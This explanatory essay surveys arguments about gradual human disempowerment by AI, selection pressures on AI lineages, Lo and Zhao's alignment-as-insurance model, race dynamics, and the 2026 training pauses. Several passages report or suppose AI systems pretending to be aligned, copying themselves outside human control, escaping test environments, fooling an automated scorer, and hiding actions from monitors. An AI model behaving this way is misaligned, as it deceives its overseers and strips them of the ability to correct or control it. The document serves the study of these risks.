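According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for more than a century. They retrieved the figures in December 2024, so the data do not include any effects of later AI systems on wages. The stable share is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because the argument concerns AI far more capable than anything in use at the time. The share could also hold steady while machines took over decisions, since a manager who approves whatever the software recommends still draws a salary.

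Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's own share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They write that algorithms already made a small share of economic decisions, in product recommendation, trading and logistics. AI companies have gone further in their own work. At Anthropic, human review of the code Claude writes has become the bottleneck. People can still refuse a change, but reviewing slows the company down, and competition gives it a reason to review less.

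### Would people still own the machines?

Tom Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that human wages may disappear, but he thinks some humans would keep economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners can stay competitive by letting AI invest for them, without giving AI systems ownership of anything. If AI systems did earn wages, their pay might fall to the cost of running them because they are so cheap to copy, and governments could tax anything above that.

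This argument applies to only some humans because, as Davidson notes, only a small fraction of people would own significant capital. He expects power to become extremely concentrated among them, which could be a catastrophe for everyone else but would not put AI in control.

Jan Kulveit replies in the discussion below the essay that someone can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit adds that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson answers that this is already true. But a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, unlike someone who lives entirely on investments.

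The example of the British king also supports the other side. Another participant points out that Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and that James II was overthrown. Later kings gave way peacefully, with those precedents in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover followed by surrenders than a slow drift that nobody noticed.

Davidson expects wealth to protect culture as well, because people with money decide what sells. He also expects that those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit thinks this gets the order wrong, since culture shapes what people want in the first place. He observes that anonymous social media accounts with almost no money behind them can influence some of the richest people in the world.

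### Advisers and voters

A trustworthy personal AI could warn its user about a bad law or a manipulative product, and negotiate on the user's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such AIs. But Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and governments would have them too, and could pay for stronger ones. Today a citizen can sometimes outwit a large company because both depend on human brains, but a cheap AI would probably lose to an expensive one. Even if every AI were equally capable, one company's AIs could share information and follow a single plan, while millions of personal AIs would serve people who want different things.

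He concludes that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. Along these lines, one commenter proposes an assembly in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and sets the rules of debate. Experiments could study how unequal AI systems would bargain, but Kulveit's research group had to cut its work on this to almost nothing for lack of funds.

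Davidson thinks the slow pace of the process is a safeguard. People would understand the problem better as it unfolded and could use AI to help solve it, whereas a takeover might become obvious only when it was too late. Voters could press politicians to tax AI profits or require human decisions while politicians still needed their support. Sociological critics complain that scenarios like this one leave out such resistance. But if wages rise before they collapse, voters may feel little threat during the period when they have the most leverage. A country that acts may also fall behind one that does not.

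### Can it happen if alignment succeeds?

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asks where the two sides disagree. Proponents may doubt that most people would get an AI aligned with them, or they may think people would lose power even if everyone had one. If the first is their only concern, better alignment and fairer access would solve much of the problem.

Davidson believes the convincing versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge. He also suspects partial alignment would not last. AI systems aligned well enough to help with alignment research would improve their successors, which would help more. Badly misaligned systems would make little progress or sabotage the work, and the danger would again be a takeover. He describes these as two basins of attraction, much as Christiano does for corrigibility.

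Davidson then argues the other side as well as he can. Companies might stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths, because flattery sells better. People might adopt ideologies that excuse handing over control, and systems that never seek power might still divert more than 99% of the resources they manage to worthless ends. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that culture would change that much, partly because older generations would no longer die off. After a couple of days' work, he guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

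Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom an AI would be aligned with. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, leaving its leaders to approve decisions they no longer make. He argues that the alternative, an AI loyal to the president personally, would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asks why the leaders would not see their loss of power coming and change the system's goals. He also asks why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

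## Selection among AI systems and human dependence

Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whose goals AI systems would be assigned to serve. Which systems spread may matter just as much. If companies run a million copies of one model and retire another, the first model's traits become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants multiply faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet all three. Models vary because developers train them differently and customers adapt them. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, even when they train a model from scratch. A successful model gets more copies and more computing power than its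 rivals, whether or not it wants to reproduce.

### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. Suppose two companies tell their AI agents to raise profits. One adds "don't break the law" and the other adds "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, people are less likely to switch off an AI that runs half of a company's daily operations than one that nobody depends on. Careful developers might therefore build safe systems and still lose the market to less safe ones.

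Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. Animals return favours when each has something to offer, and a far more capable AI might gain as little from people as people gain from ravens. Animals also make sacrifices for their relatives, but an AI's relatives are other AIs. Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but a group of only AIs would do better than one that included people, unless the people contributed something.

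Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence barely affect this argument, because selection can favour a behaviour without any system working out that power is useful. The argument's weakness is how much the word "selfish" covers. Hendrycks applies it to many cases in which an AI automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies it to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Showing that selection favours selfishness in this broad sense is much easier than showing that it favours systems which would harm people on a large scale. Lewontin's conditions also don't establish how strong the selection is. Hendrycks accepts that this is the open question, and expects strong selection if AIs adapt quickly, vary widely or face intense competition.

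### Dogs and wolves

People, however, do most of the selecting. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to the domestication of animals. Both philosophers accept that selection can work on machines. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry even considers it a better reason for worry than instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions. But breeders made dogs friendly and obedient, and the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Boudry, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, suggests that developers could select AIs for helpfulness in the same way. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, so meeting them is not enough to show that AI will turn out selfish.

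Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them in small ways. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes whose effects they partly understand, and they borrow ideas from competitors. The more they borrow, the more the lineages of AI systems mix, and the less selection can shape any one lineage.

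Buyers may also prefer docile systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection pushes AI toward flattering its users instead of dominating them, and that the real danger is a chatbot that confirms people's unrealistic beliefs. Such selection would make a power-hungry AI less likely, but it also shows the limits of domestication, because breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread even if it only seems useful.

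*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model of AIs that design their own successors. In the model, if both real usefulness and deception help a system reproduce, both evolve. The paper tentatively suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. That would help only if the systems could not cheat on the task, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident spent much of their effort trying to fool an automated scorer.

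Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make superintelligent AIs very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The dispute is therefore largely about how well people can judge AI systems and how long those systems will need people in order to reproduce.

### Alignment as insurance

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, test this idea with a mathematical model and find that dependence is not enough to make AI helpful. Suppose helpful AI makes people richer, and they spend the money on data centres that every AI can use. Unhelpful systems then gain as much as helpful ones without having contributed. Helpful behaviour spreads only if people favour the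 systems that provide it.

In the model, people can choose which AI systems to restore after a failure. A lineage is a family of systems that share a design and infrastructure, so one fault can bring them all down at once. An aligned system uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed system uses everything to make more copies. "Aligned" here describes only a system's behaviour, not its goals.

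An example with invented numbers shows why the aligned systems might win. In a normal year, a self-directed lineage grows by 20% and an aligned one by 10%. After nine normal years, a failure hits both. People restore most of the aligned systems, so that lineage keeps 80% of its size, while the self-directed lineage keeps only 10%.

| | Nine normal years | Failure year | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
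| Aligned | 1.1 a year | 0.8 | 1.89 |
| Self-directed | 1.2 a year | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Self-directed, restores itself | 1.2 a year | 0.8 | 4.13 |

The self-directed lineage has the higher average yearly growth factor, 1.09 against 1.07, but it loses almost half its size over the decade while the aligned lineage nearly doubles. This happens because growth multiplies from year to year, so one terrible year can undo nine good ones. Alignment slightly slows a lineage's growth in normal years but benefits it greatly after a failure.

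A lineage that can repair itself doesn't need the policy. If the self-directed lineage learns to restore itself to 0.8 of its size, it ends the decade at 4.13 times its original size and overtakes the aligned lineage. Keeping about 0.37 of its size would be enough to overtake it.

### The two thresholds

Lo and Zhao let a lineage mix the two behaviours, with some systems serving people and others only copying themselves. They then calculate which mixture grows fastest in the long run. The answer depends on four quantities:

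- p is the probability of a shared failure in one AI generation, which is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts from a few months to a year.
- c is the cost of alignment, as a share of a system's resources.
- s is targeting accuracy, the probability that people restore an aligned system after a failure. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s = 1 is perfect targeting and s = 1/2 means that people don't discriminate at all.
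- h is the lineage's own capacity to restore its systems, divided by the human capacity to restore them.

If people give no rewards in normal times and s is above 1/2, the fastest-growing lineage has an aligned share of

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The value of the insurance is p/c, which is high when failures are common and alignment is cheap. The formula then subtracts one amount for the help that self-directed systems receive by mistake and another for the lineage's ability to help itself.

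With a 2% chance of failure per generation and a 10% cost of alignment, the shares are as follows.

| Targeting accuracy | h = 0 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy is above

s_min = ((1 − p)c(1 + h) + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p)

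and, for a given accuracy, only if the lineage's relative ability to restore itself is below

h_max = (2s − 1)p / ((1 − p)c) − (1 − s)

In the example, alignment requires people to target with an accuracy of at least about 0.855, even if the AI cannot repair itself at all. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once the AI lineage has about a fifth of the human capacity for restoration, so AI would stop having a reason to help people before it matched them at repair.

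More reliable AI also makes the insurance less valuable. If engineers cut the chance of a shared failure from 2% to 1%, the aligned share falls from 20% to 10%, assuming perfect targeting and complete dependence.

Rewards in normal times work much better. Suppose people give some systems extra resources worth a share B of what a self-directed system normally earns, with the same accuracy s. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, the rewards offset the disadvantage of alignment even without any failures, and selection favours full alignment. For example, if s = 0.9 and c = 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

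### How the protection wears away

AI lineages could stop depending on people in two ways. First, they could spend resources on repairing themselves instead of helping people. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, each unit of resources spent on alignment brings nine units of restoration by people. Once a unit spent on self-repair brings more than nine, the fastest-growing lineage stops helping people altogether. Second, the AI population could outgrow people's capacity to restore it, even without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of systems, each system's share of their help shrinks as the population grows, while its ability to restore itself stays the same. If self-directed AI can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears for good.

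People could also stop targeting because it is a public good, meaning that its benefits are widely shared. A hospital that checks whether its AI supplier really serves patients pays for the checks, but every other hospital benefits if the supplier improves, so each hospital would rather leave the checking to others.

In the model, people who target bear a burden that others avoid. If everyone shares the benefit equally, targeting dies out, and alignment dies out with it. If those who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting spreads once the share of people doing it passes a critical level, because it then produces enough alignment to outweigh the burden. Below that level, it produces too little and declines.

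Lo and Zhao treat targeting as a trait that people inherit, so it spreads or declines as some groups have more children than others. This is the least realistic part of the model. A company can change its supplier in a month, and a government can pay for inspections out of taxes, as it does with other public goods. But people are tempted to let others do the checking even if they don't inherit the habit.

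### Penalties and pretence

Breeders reward the animals they like and stop others from reproducing. People can similarly penalize an AI by limiting how many copies of it may run. Lo and Zhao add that a system can avoid such a penalty by pretending to be aligned or by copying itself outside the channels people control.

In the model's example, alignment reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to be aligned reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%, while people misjudge one aligned system in ten. Real alignment wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. With a weaker penalty, self-directed systems grow faster. With a stronger one, pretending wins, because the penalty greatly slows the aligned systems that people misjudge but does not affect successful pretenders. Domestication can therefore work in the model, but harsher punishment does not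 always help. If people made more mistakes, or pretending slowed growth less, no penalty might work.

Penalties also require people who can still judge and restrict AI without relying on it. If AI seldom fails for a long time, keeping those skills looks like a waste of money, so people may lose them.

The alignment that human control produced can fade once that control ends. If full alignment reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per AI generation and people stop selecting among systems, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its initial value after fifty AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

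### When some alignment is too little

Selection may preserve some alignment without preserving enough of it for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

γ + Λ(fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋)

where γ is the growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity, β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity, and Λ is the weight of AI's influence, which rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If that weight can rise to a maximum of Λ_max, people need an aligned share of at least

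f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max) / (β₊ + β₋)

If AI's influence has no maximum and its benefits and harms are equally large, people need half of its activity to be aligned. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, restoration alone never keeps more than 20% of it aligned. If AI can also outgrow the human population without human help, alignment persists at this low level while the number of people falls toward zero.

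The result is different if AI cannot restore itself at all. When the human population shrinks, people can repair fewer systems, and each new failure destroys more of the AI population. AI's influence then weakens, and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot decline to zero if AI's influence has a maximum and the human capacity for repair falls to zero as the human population does.

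The proof rules out a permanent decline to zero but not a very deep fall in population. In the model, humanity could recover from a population of half a person. A real population that fell to a few hundred might die out through inbreeding or bad luck, even if the AI that caused the decline had stopped working.

If AI can restore itself well enough to outgrow people without their help, a decline in the human population can reinforce itself. Fewer people provide less restoration, so AI systems gain less by helping them. The systems then help less, and the population falls further. Growth can also reinforce itself, since more people can provide more restoration, which makes alignment more valuable.

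Lo and Zhao simulated this case 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the failures. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew, and the aligned share passed the required level in the fourth generation. In another, the first generation had only one failure, AI became dominant before enough of it was aligned, and the human population fell toward zero. People won within ten generations in 52% of the runs.

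In this version of the model, extinction is an attractor in the mathematical sense. Once AI systems far outnumber people and most of them are self-directed, a small recovery in the human population doesn't last. Near the edge of the basin of attraction, whether the world moves toward extinction or away from it depends on chance.

### How far to trust the model

The extinction result depends heavily on the equation for human growth. Lo and Zhao explain why AI might stop helping people, but they only assume that self-directed AI harms people and that the harm grows with the number of systems. They don't model how the harm would happen, and the equation has no terms for food, land, wages or weapons. It also assumes that benefits from AI make the population grow, whereas the doomsday forecast of 1960 failed partly because people had fewer children as they became richer.

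Nobody has fitted the model to data either. Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that would have destroyed AI systems if people had not restored them, so even a rough value for p is a guess. They tried 400,000 random combinations of parameters in which AI could not restore itself. Selection produced enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them, or 36% if people also gave rewards worth 20% in normal times. They warn that these are not probabilities of real outcomes, because the parameter ranges were illustrative. The comparison still suggests that continuous rewards could protect people far better than help after a disaster.

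Lineages are also less separate in reality than in the model. If companies copy each other's training methods, an aligned lineage may not keep its advantage. Systems within a lineage may act together, as most of the attackers in the Hugging Face incident did. Lo and Zhao find that a lineage whose systems all make the same choice can no longer spread its risk by mixing behaviours, so selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example with a 2% chance of failure, a 10% cost and perfect targeting, alignment then disappears once the lineage has about 0.6% of the human capacity for restoration, instead of 20%.

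Selection may be too slow to matter. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, the AI population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to its long-run mixture. At two generations a year, that is 300 years or more, and designers would replace the technology many times before then. Selection would matter sooner if AI systems designed and released their own successors within hours, as Hendrycks thinks they might.

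The systems in the model do not plan. A real AI that understood the rule for restoration could serve people well for as long as it needed them while quietly building its own capacity for repair. People currently build the data centres, supply the power and restart failed systems, but they can plan too, and could decide not to hand all of that work to AI.

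## Do competition and delay defeat the brakes?

Defenders of the third premise, failed correction, give two main reasons why people could see a danger coming, decide to slow down, and still fail to do so. The first is that a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival, and the second is that political institutions move more slowly than AI.

### A race that punishes caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the first reason into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes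 a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then chooses the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. Cutting safety pays until the two effects balance, at se/μ = 1/n. This gives

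s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the result is above 1.

With μ = 2 and five bitter rivals (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level s of 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%. With only two such teams, it is zero. All five teams would prefer a race in which everyone was completely safe, because each could then expect a payoff of 0.2 (a one-in-five chance of a success worth 1) instead of 0.08. But if four teams were completely safe, the fifth would gain by taking less care, and the others would then have reason to do the same. When every team chooses 0.4, the race is in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its safety level alone.

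More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak and smaller ones if it is strong. If every team knows every other team's capability, the result depends on the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up and on e, the enmity between teams. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, and the added risk is not worth taking if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower. A leader with a margin of 0.3 over a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore builds an AI with a 30% chance of working as intended. If e is 0.5, the chance is 60%.

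The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. For two teams with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with full knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

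Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or working towards common aims. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge, but merging concentrates power, a drawback the model leaves out. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* lists competition among the things that help to prevent this.

The model also covers only one race, which ends in a single gamble. No accident frightens the teams partway through, no government intervenes, and the teams judge the danger correctly. A team that underestimated the danger would take even fewer precautions. And the model assumes that safety precautions always slow a team down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices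 attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

In the model, such an effect would reduce the score a team loses by being safer. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, the five bitter rivals would choose a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. But Amodei admits that although a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. That is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are.

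### When the response takes longer than the problem

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If AI capability doubles every D months and a political response takes L months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the response arrives.

Suppose capability doubles every 4 months. Officials need 6 months to agree on what went wrong, legislators need 12 to pass a law, and companies get 6 more to comply. The whole response takes 24 months, or six doublings, so a law written for today's systems first applies to systems 64 times as capable.

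Halving the response time to 12 months reduces the factor from 64 to 8. Slowing AI progress so that capability doubles every 8 months has the same effect, so it can compensate for a slow government response. A single pause helps much less: if all progress stopped for six weeks during the 24 months, AI systems would still be about 50 times as capable when the law took effect as those it was written for.

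Some responses can remain useful even if capability grows by a large factor. A filter that recognises today's hacking methods may fail completely against a system 64 times as capable. A rule that no company may start a large training run until outsiders have checked its security would stay useful for much longer, although the check would get harder. It is also unclear what "64 times as capable" would mean for a system's ability to escape human control, which may not grow in step with test scores.

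Not every response needs a law. A developer can stop a training run within hours of noticing something wrong, so companies control the fastest brake, but a company that uses it loses ground to its competitors. Correction fails across the board only if competition keeps companies from using this brake and delay defeats the slower one that governments operate.

### Would society push back?

Both reasons assume a passive public. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for the same assumption. He argues that the feedback in both scenarios only reinforces the danger, and that people in them lose their work and influence but hardly resist.

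In reality, he argues, people act on their interpretation of what is happening to them, whether or not it is accurate. The public might blame AI for a wave of layoffs even if bad management was the real cause. Shared interpretations can become movements. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection against AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

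He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. Countries are therefore unlikely to all slide at the same speed, and one that resisted could show others that it was possible. In the race model, however, a country that holds back may also lose ground to the others.

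Jedlička's main idea is the "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. If enough people believe that machines are about to take over, they may change how companies develop AI, or stop them, before any machine could take over, and so make the prediction false. The panic of September 2026 fits the first part of this description, because people were reacting to a forecast more than to harm they had suffered. To meet his definition, however, the reaction must also be strong enough to redirect the development, use or government of AI.

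He overstates his case in saying that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. He grants elsewhere that both discuss ways of governing AI, and that Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt but expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. His own examples only partly support him. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks. He also expects some people to fight for AI because their jobs depend on it or because they have grown attached to AI companions. He concedes that the gradual scenarios could play out much as written for a long time before any unrest interrupted them, and that past luck with technology doesn't guarantee future luck.

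So he makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but he doesn't rule out a turbulent one. To show that correction would work, he would need evidence that a backlash would be aimed at the right target and would come while people still had leverage. Strikes, for example, work only as long as employers need the strikers. Those who expect correction to fail would also have to show that resistance stays too weak at every stage. Weak resistance to today's AI is little evidence of how a society would respond after half its workforce had lost its income.

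Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for confidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but slowly enough for people to adapt. A new AI method has little effect until someone turns it into a useful product and organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Regulators and the fear of lawsuits make adoption slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine. Meanwhile, people can apply ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may access, and automatic shut-offs.

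If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, calculations of delay should use the rate at which AI's role in society grows, because governments mostly have to respond to what AI does in society, not to what the newest model can do in a laboratory. If that role doubled every 4 years instead of every 4 months, it would grow by only about 40% during the 24 months a government took to respond. They also deny that races always erode safety, and cite self-driving cars as an industry in which more careful companies have done better.

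Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works only if serious harm comes after adoption. This is plausible for the slow replacement of workers and officials, but much less plausible for AI companies, which can use a new model the day it is ready. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside a developer's own test, so no customer had to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore need to show either that such incidents stay small or that ordinary safeguards also work inside the companies.

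### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Because no tools existed for deliberately slowing automated AI development, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but did not ask their employers to stop.

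The first pause came within weeks and lasted two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, and that the company moved resources to safety.

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. It called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours that Saturday. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of these companies could in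 theory have slowed down at any time. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a joint effort.

Eight days after the essay, OpenAI had to stop again because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

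This is an example of corrective feedback. An incident led to a halt within days, the halt led to repairs, and AI helped find the faults. But outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review of OpenAI's systems had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

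Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns its basic abilities from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that they are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

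The delay was only partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. But the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Those transfers could outlast the six-week delay and matter more.

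If capability doubles every 4 months, the pauses have held it back by the following amounts at most.

| Pause or delay | Length | Growth in that time at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 8% |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | 6% |
| Anthropic, November to January | at least 6 weeks | at least 27% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that all progress at the company stopped.

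Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, questions whether Anthropic gave up anything of value. Anthropic alone knew the original start date and will decide when its security is good enough. According to the post, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, perhaps partly because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

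The author nevertheless believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If the announcement helped to cause the rise in the share price, the delay may have been too small to matter to investors. The rise may also be a sign of the Race to the Top, in which a company profits from a reputation for caution.

### Rules that repeat

A one-off delay only moves the schedule back, while a delay that recurs with every model slows development. Amodei announced a recurring delay too. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Tech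 Trenches, he wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The table shows how much capability grows during a 24-month government response, assuming that each doubling takes one new frontier model and that the wait is added to the usual 4 months.

| Wait after each model | Time per doubling | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 64-fold |
| 14 days | 4.5 months | 42-fold |
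| 60 days | 6 months | 16-fold |
| 90 days | 7 months | 11-fold |

A 90-day wait would thus do far more than any pause in 2026. The real effect would be smaller than this suggests, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the same experiment can serve both safety research and work the rule covers. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

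In a statement the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would change over time, and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. The limits would restrict how capable AI becomes rather than how fast it develops. They would address the fear of a superintelligence directly, but a company could comply for years without slowing down.

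### Promises to the White House

The White House rejected strict rules in favour of a promise from AI companies. On 29 September, six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its layers of protection, which include controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent outside auditor. A committee of each company's board is to review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

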